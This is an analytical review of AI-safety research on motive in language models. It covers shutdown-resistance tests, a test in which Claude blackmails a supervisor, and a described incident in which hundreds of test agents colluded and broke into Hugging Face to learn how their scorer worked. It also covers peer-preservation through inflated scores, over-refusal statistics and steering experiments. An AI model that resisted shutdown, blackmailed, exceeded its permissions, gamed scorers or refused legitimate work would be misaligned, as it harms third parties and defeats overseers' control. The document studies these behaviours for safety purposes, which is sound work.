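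The mismatches show that a model's account of why it skipped a report can be wrong in both directions, so the absence of stated avoidance is only weak evidence that there was none. Much better evidence is that all four models read the free records when nothing depended on the result. Neither mismatch shows that a model was hiding a motive. A number is easier to cite than a difference in phrasing, and it can also be reasonable to acknowledge that a problem is likely but skip the report because the problem would be trivial.

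### Reasoning towards a conclusion

An agent that reads evidence and then explains it away uses motivated reasoning, in which something other than the evidence steers it towards a conclusion. This is different from willful ignorance of the evidence, but may have the same motive.

In SAFE, the label "rationalisation" applied to any justification that played down a problem, including accurate ones. Gemini gave this label to 98–99% of the justifications from models that read about a problem and launched anyway. In one case, o3 wrote that a mislabelled setting in the documentation did not need fixing before launch, which was true. A better test is whether models keep making the same excuses when they are no longer true. Tafveez took cases where models had launched, with or without a partial fix, and changed the finding to one that was harder to fix. The models then halted every time. An agent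 determined to launch would probably have found another excuse in at least some of these cases.

Howe and Carroll (2025) give a clearer example of distortion in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They found that models trained towards goals that conflict with their written principles learn to justify breaking those principles, by reinterpreting them or playing down the conflict. The models were given the principles, so they were not ignorant of them. Their reasoning fits the definition of motivated reasoning, because training had steered it towards a conclusion that the principles did not support.

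Slanted reasoning does not by itself show that the models had a motive. Training may have produced only two habits, giving a certain answer and writing a plausible argument for whatever answer follows. Together, these habits would produce slanted reasoning even if the model did not want the conclusion to be true or want to act on it. A press officer who defends every decision of a ministry has the second habit without wanting any particular decision. The fact that the bias came from training is only a weak reason to doubt that the models had a motive, because people also get many of their motives from evolution and upbringing.

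The two explanations, motive and habit, predict different behaviour in other situations. Someone who wants a conclusion will usually try to protect it in more than one way, for example by reading the favourable reviews first and leaving the critical ones for later. Before one of these trained models answers, a tester could let it choose between reading a document likely to support its trained answer and one likely to count against it. If the model picked the supportive document, and did so more often as the other became more damaging, it would make sense to speak of a motive. If it chose at random and then argued for the same answer, habit would be enough to explain the slant. An interpretationist could accept the first result as showing a desire, while a representationalist would still want to find a state inside the model that produced both the choice and the argument.

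Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of American political opinion with ten models to test whether the models showed the same motivated reasoning as people. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law, and those who learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The researchers gave the models the same information and questions, without assigning them a persona, and measured whether the experimental conditions that raised support among people also raised it among models.

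They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across models and studies, the values ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and the researchers found no strong match for any model. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four studies. Several models declined more often in some conditions than in others, so pressure on a model may affect whether it answers as well as what it says.

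The result does not show that models are free of motivated reasoning. A reminder of party loyalty can only influence someone who has a party, so a model without one would not respond even if it had other strong motives. Pate and colleagues cite other researchers who found human-like motivated reasoning after assigning models a persona, which would suggest that the bias comes from the persona. In their own follow-up test, though, giving models demographic characteristics did not reproduce the human pattern. The safest conclusion is that researchers cannot assume that what biases people will bias a model in the same way.

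### Judges that change a correct verdict

Companies increasingly use one AI agent to check whether another has finished its task. The checking agent, or judge, can run code and inspect files, so it does not have to rely on what anyone claims. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026) tested whether a false hint would still mislead it. They had four models judge tasks from five collections, three times each, and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note added to the prompt claiming, without evidence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

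The note made a judge reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, depending on the model and the collection. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but failed the agent because of the expert's supposed opinion. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work changed about one correct verdict in ten.

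Three other runs of AI models compared each judge's work with and without the note to find out what had gone wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, between 67% and 75% of the harmful changes were cases of over-trust, in which the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases the judge invented support for the note, or stopped looking at the first sign that the note was right. The two open-weight models showed a more even mix of these failures. The classification is approximate, partly because Opus 4.7 was one of the classifiers and had the deciding vote when they disagreed.

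Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias and attribute it to "motivated deference". Confirmation bias is a fair name for stopping at the first sign in the note's favour, but deferring to an expert can be reasonable. For example, a judge might think that its own check is right 80% of the time, that the expert is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If it finds that the agent succeeded and the expert disagrees, the odds of success are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so it should change its verdict. The judges could not know that the researchers had made the expert always disagree with them. After seeing the note, Sonnet corrected 30% of the verdicts it had first got wrong.

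This defence is weaker for the database, where the judge could count the rows and an expert's opinion should have added little. It fails for invented evidence. But trusting authority too much does not give a judge a motive for wanting the agent to have failed. The judges usually investigated, so most of the changed verdicts don't involve ignorance, willful or otherwise. The cases where a judge stopped early come closest to willful ignorance, but even there the simplest explanation is that the note seemed to have already answered the question.

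A single instruction not to rely on earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful changes from 18% to 5% and its helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The instruction should have had less effect on an agent that wanted to believe the note, so this result also looks more like misplaced trust than wishful thinking.

### A test of all the conditions

None of these experiments tests every condition for willful ignorance. A tester could do so by adapting the hidden-information game to the hospital's agent. The tester plants a fault in the triage program that would harm patients but not lower the agent's score, since launching always earns 100 points and halting earns none. The tester also includes a failed test in the deployment log and asks separate copies of the agent how likely a fault is, to confirm that the log gives grounds for suspicion. In the instructions, the tester explains that the audit would show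 whether the program has a fault and that the agent must take the findings into account. The agent restates this rule before it begins.

To make sure the agent doesn't just overlook the audit, the tester requires it to use one of two equally simple commands, one that opens the audit and one that archives it unread. This copies Larson and Capra's two folders. The tester compares four conditions. In the first, the tester tells the agent about the fault in the prompt. In the second, the agent chooses a command before deciding whether to launch. In the third, the agent first commits to what it will do if there is a fault and what it will do if there is none, then chooses a command. The fourth is like the second, except that the agent loses five points for archiving the audit unread.

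| Explanation | Told of the fault | Chooses before deciding | Chooses after committing itself | Pays to archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willful ignorance | Usually halts | Often archives the audit | Opens it more often | Sometimes archives it anyway |
| Concern for patients | Halts | Opens it | Has no strong reason either way | Opens it |
| Disinterest in patients | Launches | Has no reason to prefer either | Has no reason to prefer either | Opens it to save points |
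| Habit of hurrying to the launch | Usually halts | Often archives it | Archives it as often as before | Archives it about as often |

The most important comparison is between the first two conditions. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, 74% of people chose fairly when they knew the consequences, but only 56% looked when they could avoid knowing. A similar gap in the agent would mean that it sometimes skips an audit it would have acted on if it had read it. The third and fourth conditions would show whether it was avoiding the knowledge or just hurrying. An agent with the boss's motive would be harder to detect, since it would launch even when told of the fault. But it might still give up points to leave the audit unread.

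The original game is probably in models' training data, so the tester should also vary the story and the agent's persona, and check that any avoidance does not depend on a particular story or persona. Varying the moral tone of the prompt would be especially useful. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu suggests that people are more inclined to willful ignorance when a decision is framed in moralistic terms, because this threatens their self-image. A model protecting something like a self-image should therefore open the audit less often when the prompt stresses the duty to protect patients, while a model that had only learned to link such language with caution should open it more often.

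## Disobedience in tests and in real incidents

If a model is rebellious, whether it obeys should depend on who gives an instruction and whether it is an order or a suggestion. Confusion, a competing goal or a moral objection should not produce this pattern. A high rate of disobedience is therefore weak evidence of rebelliousness until researchers have varied the source of the order and found that the rate changes.

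Researchers designed the best-known tests of disobedience to find out whether models would let people switch them off, not to study rebelliousness. The results are still relevant to rebelliousness because the researchers varied how forcefully they told models to accept shutdown and, in one version, removed the conflict that made accepting it inconvenient.

### Shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems one at a time. Partway through, the models received a notice that asking for the next problem would switch them off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to go on answering problems. The published version of the study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covers thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the study the most comprehensive assessment of its kind and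 reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the testers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. It is also doubtful that the models disobeyed, because they received notice that a shutdown was coming but nobody had told them to accept it.

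Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 now resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When they told the model to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's rate was 67%. When they wrote that the instruction took priority over any other, the rate fell to 2%.

The direction of this change is better evidence about rebelliousness than the high starting figures. If a model resisted because it disliked being commanded, a more emphatic command should have produced at least as much resistance. Grok 4 instead resisted less each time the testers strengthened the order, and almost stopped once they said the order took priority over the maths. It behaved like an employee who has two instructions from the same manager and keeps working on the first until told which matters more.

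Another 2025 test, by Anthropic, attracted more attention. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an extramarital affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is more disturbing than carrying on with maths problems, but it is no better as evidence of rebelliousness, because the model was opposing a decision that would have ended its work. To show that it also rejected the supervisor's authority, it would have to resist orders that did not threaten its work.

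### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that Palisade's models had been unsure what the testers wanted. The team built its own version of the maths test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each variant 1,000 times. It counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown by asking for the next problem straight after the notice.

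| What the team told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, after the maths is finished | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted as resistance. In the second variant, which did include an order to comply, some of the remaining 16% of runs included attempts to interfere with the shutdown. Whenever the model failed to comply in that variant, its reasoning text mentioned a need to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

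The reasoning text also suggests that the model often treated the notice as a puzzle. In the first variant, 33% of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the notice was part of the real challenge. The second variant, which gave a clear warning, had fewer non-compliant runs, but 89% of them included such reasoning. An agent that gets past an obstacle because it thinks its tester wants it to is trying to please the tester, even if it has guessed wrong.

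The team also found no failures in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini when it used the wording that had worked for Gemini. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Google DeepMind does not claim that the wording would work everywhere, and accepts that the models may have a mild preference for staying on.

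When the team tried Palisade's own clarified instructions, they worked less well than the team's version, which may have helped by explaining how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, but that was a failure under the strict measure. Thorstad uses the result to argue that clearer instructions remove the problem. The argument is convincing for the three models the team tested, but the team did not test Grok 4, which had resisted most.

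In the second variant, two instructions conflicted and the model sometimes ranked them wrongly. This describes the failure more accurately than "ambiguity" does, because the model had been told that a notice might come and that it must comply, which most people would understand. Commenters on the team's post made the related objection that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model may resist shutdown because it has worked this out, and comply only because explicit instructions currently carry more weight. Another commenter replied that the model could resist without a general drive to survive, if it recognized that a shutdown would stop its current task.

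Neither side of that dispute assumes that the model is rebellious. On both accounts, the model resists because shutting down would stop it from finishing its task, so it would be expected to resist a polite request in the same situation. The last row of the table supports this. When the maths was already done, all three models obeyed every time, even though the order to shut down came from the same source and required the same act.

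Whether clear instructions will keep working is an open question. One test, proposed in a one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, is to try to bring the resistance back while keeping the instructions clear, for example by raising the stakes. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes newer findings of a different kind, in which models protected other models from shutdown, for instance by inflating their scores, often without any explicit incentive. The wish to finish a task explains this behavior less easily. But the behavior would more naturally show loyalty to another model than hostility to orders, unless the models also resisted instructions that threatened no model.

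### Deference to bad rules

We might expect a model with a general dislike of authority to side with people who resist it. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), simulated users asked models for help getting around a rule, and in most cases the rule did not deserve obedience. One kind of case involved a housing policy that discriminated based on family status. In others, an employer had changed a rule retroactively, or the body imposing the rule had no jurisdiction. Some rules were reasonable in general, but the user had a good reason to break them this time. A smaller set of sound and fairly applied rules served as a control.

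The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 such cases, involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. They removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the user's plan involved a separate wrong such as forgery. They then collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, giving the models no instructions beyond the user's message.

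The models refused 75.4% of the requests to get around a bad rule. This figure includes sympathetic replies that offered general information or suggested a complaint but gave no practical way to get around the rule. Some requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

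The models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of all the cases involving bad rules, and in more than half of their refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a bad rule but don't act on this. The 57.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the model that classified the replies found such discussion in them more readily than human reviewers did.

Models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and 4.2% of requests to evade good ones, so their refusals depended somewhat on whether the rule was good. They helped most often, 32.9% of the time, when the authority was illegitimate. Because the rules also differed from case to case, that higher rate could reflect who made the rule, the rule itself, or both.

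These results count against a general rebellious trait. In conflicts between a tenant and a landlord, the models usually sided with the landlord, even though the landlord had given them no instructions and the tenant was the one asking for help. The evidence is only moderately strong, because one can resent one's own superiors and still tell other people to follow the rules. The results also don't show that the models respect authority. If post-training penalised helping with anything that sounded like rule-breaking, a model could learn to refuse such requests regardless of who made the rule or why.

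Grok 4 is the most interesting exception. It helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules, more than any other model, and in a separate study with a different method it was also the model that kept resisting shutdown after a plain instruction to comply. Both results fit an unusually strong tendency to complete whatever task it is given, which is nearly the opposite of rebelliousness. Grok 4 also helped users evade 33.5% of the good rules, so it did what users asked with little regard for the rule. In the maths test too, it gave great weight to the task the user had set.

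### Conscientious refusal

Developers do not want complete obedience either. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company aims for. It says that Claude may disagree with anyone who instructs it, including Anthropic, and may decline to take part in work it judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would. Claude should disagree openly, by raising concerns, proposing an alternative or declining. It should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist being shut down or retrained. The constitution also says that a refusal should aim at not taking part rather than at controlling what happens.

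If Claude were the hospital's agent and concluded that the triage program would harm patients, the constitution would allow it to refuse to launch the program and explain why. Claude could not pretend to launch the program or secretly break it so that nobody else could launch it. If the people responsible for Claude told it to stop working altogether, it could object, but it should stop.

The constitution allows such refusals, so even an outright refusal of an order from Anthropic would be poor evidence that Claude rejects Anthropic's authority. Resistance to shutdown would be stronger evidence, because the constitution rules it out even for an agent that believes it is right. But a model might still resist because shutdown conflicts with its task, as in the maths test.

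The models in *Blind Refusal* mostly failed to meet this standard because they deferred too readily to rules. A conscientious objector considers whether an act is wrong and acts on the answer. Many of the models considered whether a rule was unjust, but refused to help users get around it whatever they concluded. Claude and Gemini came closest to distinguishing good rules from bad ones, though no model both frequently helped users get around bad rules and consistently refused to undermine good ones.

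### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three people from outside the company examine the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. Two were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

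Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

This was disobedience in the plain sense. The instructions required each agent to solve its task in one particular way, and any other way would count as a failure. Agents often wrote that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face, so they had not simply misunderstood. A few withdrew for this reason, but most carried on, including one that noted the attack was out of scope and added "task impossible, peers doing it".

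The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and had already worked out the answers by other means. They believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. They found that 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30 others, the main motive was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. In fact, the scorer checked only the answers, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

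Cheating for a better score differs from rejecting the authority of the people who set the test. A student who steals the marking scheme breaks the examiners' rules but still wants their approval. The motives that Wijk and colleagues list include curiosity, helping other agents and carrying out assignments from them, but not resentment of OpenAI or its rules. An agent might have had such a motive without writing it down, but there would be reason to think so only if resentment explained something that the wish to pass does not.

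Which tasks the trouble arose on is better evidence than what the agents wrote. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (93/198 compared with 7/700). All the agents had to obey the same rule from the same company. If they had objected to the rule because of its source, those with solvable tasks should have broken it too. The difference may be partly because agents with easier tasks finished before they came across the other agents, but that also suggests that they were content to finish and stop.

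The agents were also very obedient to one another. One had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it a six-minute deadline. Another asked the group for permission to email a stranger to ask for access to some data, and dropped the idea when one agent vetoed it as manipulative. Several ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances or end their own runs because other agents had asked them to. This obedience is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation or a general dislike of orders.

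It doesn't rule out a dislike of OpenAI's orders in particular, since sailors who mutiny against their captain may obey the leader of the mutiny without question. But mutineers know whom they are opposing, and these agents seldom mentioned the people in charge. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none in which it did. One reason agents gave was that reporting the problem was not their task. They often tried to get round automatic checks, but their reasoning rarely mentioned hiding from people.

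OpenAI attributes the incident partly to training. It found in the research model's training records that the model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating in similar ways, which would have strengthened the habit. It also thinks that training agents to work in teams led them to cooperate without authorisation. Teamwork training is a more direct explanation than shared rebelliousness for why agents accepted goals from strangers on a message board.

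After the incident, OpenAI repeated this kind of test with the software and standing instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. According to OpenAI's technical report, those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. More explicit direction from the company therefore seems to have made the models more obedient, as it did with Grok 4, although the change of software may explain some of the effect.

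An agent can be dangerous without being rebellious. Seven hundred agents that break into a company to improve their scores can do as much damage as they would if they hated their makers. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When OpenAI published its account in August 2026, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it studied how its models behaved and checked its safeguards.

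### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident, Summerfield and colleagues published a critique of research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They argued that this research was repeating three mistakes from the attempts to teach apes language. Researchers had been too ready to see human traits in other agents, had relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had lacked a theory of what would count as evidence.

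The ape research illustrates the problem with anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe once saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers took this as a new name for the swan. Sceptics, including Herbert Terrace, pointed out that she might have been naming the water and the bird in turn. Even a careful description of a single occasion could not settle the matter. Researchers would also need to know how often Washoe produced pairs of signs that made no sense, which people were less likely to remember.

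The story of Claude's blackmail has the same weakness when people tell it without saying how often it happened or what the model did when it faced no threat of shutdown. Saying that a model "resists" shutdown can also mislead, because it suggests a struggle to survive. Google DeepMind's strict count of failures to comply included runs in which the model paused to hand in its answers, so the word gives the wrong picture of most of the runs behind the 7% figure.

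The evidence has arguably improved since then. The Google DeepMind team changed one part of the set-up at a time and ran each version hundreds of times. *Blind Refusal* included good rules for comparison, and its classifier was not told which model had written each reply. The Hugging Face incident is also evidence against the suspicion that models misbehave only in contrived stories, because the agents broke into a real company without being asked.

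The reply is right that nobody can now dismiss large-scale disobedience by AI agents as anecdotal. But better controls have mostly weakened the case for a rebellious motive, since the resistance disappeared when the task no longer conflicted with the order. The incident, which is the most dramatic evidence, had no controls. Most of what we know about the agents' motives comes from excerpts that another AI selected from transcripts often millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to select them, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Nim's trainers had a similar problem, because they were contributing to the performance they were judging.

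### Changing the source of an order

To test the hospital's agent for rebelliousness, a tester could write twenty harmless instructions, such as reading the audit before the launch, dating every log entry, or stopping after the third file. The tester would present each instruction as an order from the hospital in some runs and as a suggestion from a colleague with no authority over the agent in others. The tester would keep the instruction in the same place in the prompt and at roughly the same length. No other task would conflict with it, and the agent would first say who was in charge, to confirm that it understood.

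| Explanation | When the hospital orders it | When a colleague suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelliousness | Complies less often, whatever the instruction | Complies more often |
| Ordinary deference | Complies more often | Complies less often |
| Conscientious refusal | Refuses only what it judges wrong | Refuses the same things |
| A competing goal | Fails when the instruction conflicts with the goal | Fails in the same cases |
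| Incapacity | Fails at the same instructions | Fails at the same instructions |

The test could be fairly small. If the agent complied with 80% of orders and 90% of suggestions in 400 independent runs of each, the difference of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.5 points and would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should include both trivial and important instructions, since a gap that appeared with only one rule would suggest an objection to that rule. The tester should also phrase the orders in several ways, because a harsh one might prompt the model to play a rebel from fiction.

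No published experiment seems to have combined all these features, but some have combined a few of them. Google DeepMind mentions one by Schlatter and colleagues, who put the instruction to allow shutdown in either the user's message or the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come from a developer. They were somewhat surprised to find that models obeyed it less often in the system prompt. Resentment of the higher authority could explain this, but so could the instruction's separation from the maths task. The task stayed in the user's message, so the model may have treated it as the more recent or more specific request. The experiment also had no version in which accepting the shutdown was only a suggestion.

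Yilin Geng and colleagues came closer to isolating the source in *Control Illusion* (2025). They gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions about simple matters such as formatting, and varied which instruction was supposed to have priority. The models did not reliably prefer an instruction placed in the system prompt. Attributing an instruction to someone with social authority or expertise did more to make the models follow it, whereas it would have made a rebellious model less likely to do so.

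## Measurements inside the model, and whose attitude they show

If a tester found that the hospital's agent followed suggestions more often than orders, the result would show that the source of an instruction mattered, but not what in the model made it matter. Researchers can look for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A list of thousands of activations fixes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in that space.

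### Finding and testing a direction

To find a direction for carelessness, a researcher has a model answer the same questions under instructions to be careless and under instructions to be careful. The researcher averages the activations for each kind of instruction and subtracts the careful average from the careless one.

In a simplified example, a model has only two activations. Its careless answers produce (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average (5, 4), and its careful answers produce (1, −1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 0). Subtracting the careful average from the careless one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). To score a new answer, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The careful average scores 1.2 and the careless average 6.2. If the activations are (4, 2) while the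 agent is deploying the triage program, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, slightly nearer to the careless average.

This score only correlates with behaviour. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researcher steers the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model runs. Subtracting two units from (4, 2) gives (2.8, 0.4), which scores 2. If the agent then opens the audit more often, and an equal push in a random direction has no such effect, the direction plays a causal role. Its label may still be wrong. If the careless answers were also shorter, the direction would partly reflect length, and steering might only change how much the agent writes.

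### Directions for character traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this method to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen's team found directions for seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding the evil direction made a model behave badly, and subtracting it suppressed the bad behaviour.

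These directions help explain a surprising discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give violent advice and express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code. Further training can work like steering because it can in effect add a fixed amount of an existing direction to the activations. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that training reaches its target more easily by moving a model along the evil direction than by teaching it only the narrow habit. Similarly, a hospital that trained its agent on records of staff skipping checks might end up with an agent that was careless about everything. General carelessness would resemble a character trait more than a habit confined to deployments would.

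Apathy is the closest of the seven traits to disinterest. But a model told to act apathetic will probably write listless prose, so the apathy direction may mostly capture a writing style. A tester could steer the hospital's agent along that direction and see whether it leaves a free audit unread or just describes the audit in duller language. Even if the agent left the audit unread, it might only be apathetic about everything, like Lynch's depressed Burke, rather than disinterested in patients. The trait directions also tend to shift together during training, so a change in behaviour after steering may not be due to the trait the researcher intended to change.

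### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They discarded answers that were out of character and averaged the activations from the rest for each character. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. The dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from evaluators and consultants to bards and ghosts, and the models' default persona lay close to the evaluators.

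The researchers computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average of all the characters from the average for the default persona, then compared it with directions for 240 traits. In Qwen, the directions for "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards the Assistant, and the one for "subversive" pointed away. "Nonchalant" was among the traits least like Qwen's default persona, and "procrastinator" was among the characters least like Llama's. Indifference and defiance therefore seem out of character for these assistants, although an assistant can still leave a file unread for other reasons.

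The axis also affects conduct. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful answers in 65–89% of cases, compared with at most 4.5% when the models received only the harmful question. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate. The researchers then tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which changes the activations only when they stray too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

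Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is the score from the toy example, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds three units of v when the score is 2 and changes nothing when the score is 6. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability.

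In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models' activations stayed near the Assistant while the models helped with code or writing. They drifted away when a user confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. Their position depended mainly on the latest user message, so the hospital's agent is probably close to the Assistant while it deploys software. The hospital could check this by measuring the agent's activations. If the agent skips audits only when its activations have moved away from the Assistant, role-play is a more likely explanation. If it skips them while close to the Assistant, the omission is part of how the default persona behaves. The hospital could not tell from distance alone which character had taken over, since angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant but demons gave more harmful answers.

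### A direction for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices instead of acted traits, so they were less likely to find only a style. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to give each task a preference score. Then they trained a probe to predict these scores from the activations at the end of each task's prompt. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of training.

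A probe could do this by recognising types of task, such as mathematics, without detecting any preference. The researchers therefore kept the tasks the same and changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography that the model had to adopt. The character was fascinated by talks on AI in one version and found them painfully dull in the other. When the researchers compared the two versions for Gemma, the probe ranked the relevant task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

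The researchers steered Gemma by adding the preference direction to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. From the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. The same method did not control Qwen's choices, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

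If the hospital's agent assigned a low internal score to reading the audit just before skipping it, and raising that score made the agent read it, that would be better evidence of aversion than the agent's report of boredom. But it would not show whether the agent was averse to tedium or to bad news.

Refusals are also a poor guide to what has changed inside a model, because opposite changes can both produce them. When the researchers steered Gemma strongly in the negative direction, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. Strong steering in the positive direction sometimes made it turn work down as beneath it. The same positive steering raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so refusals that look like contempt for orders can come from a change that also makes a model more obedient to other requests.

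In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemma routine requests that contained a hidden ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Steering on the words that described the problem could stop Gemma from raising it. In harmless versions of the requests, negative steering on the corresponding words made Gemma report a non-existent problem in 49% of runs, compared with 2% when the researchers steered on a neutral passage. An agent might read about a fault in the audit and fail to mention it because it represents that passage favourably. This could look like willful ignorance to the hospital.

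The preferences also depended on the persona. When Gemma was the default Assistant, its score for harmful answers was 4.5 points lower than for harmless ones. When the researchers told it to be a man who enjoys cruelty, its score for harmful answers was 1.2 points higher. A similar probe that used a separate model's encoding of the text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably does not explain it. The reversal was clear only in Gemma and only at the end of an answer; elsewhere the gap shrank without reversing. Steering along the Assistant's direction controlled choices under all six other personas they tried.

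One of the six personas was a slacker, whose prompt described effort as its enemy. The probe trained on the slacker was the best of the personas' probes at predicting its own persona's choices, but the worst at predicting other personas' choices. So a preference for easy work may have a partly separate internal basis. This preference is still not disinterest, because the prompt gave the slacker a strong aversion to effort.

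### Directions for emotions

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used stories about characters feeling different emotions to find directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). In a simulated company, steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The opposite steering reduced the rate to zero. This fits the view that the model uses blackmail to prevent an outcome, but it does not rule out resentment as another cause.

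Sofroniew and colleagues describe these states as functional emotions, without claiming that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act for as long as the threat lasts. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion directions change what it writes but don't reorganise its processing in this way, because every step runs through the same fixed computation. They also find it suspicious that each emotion has one consistent direction, since brain imaging shows that the same human emotion produces different patterns on different occasions.

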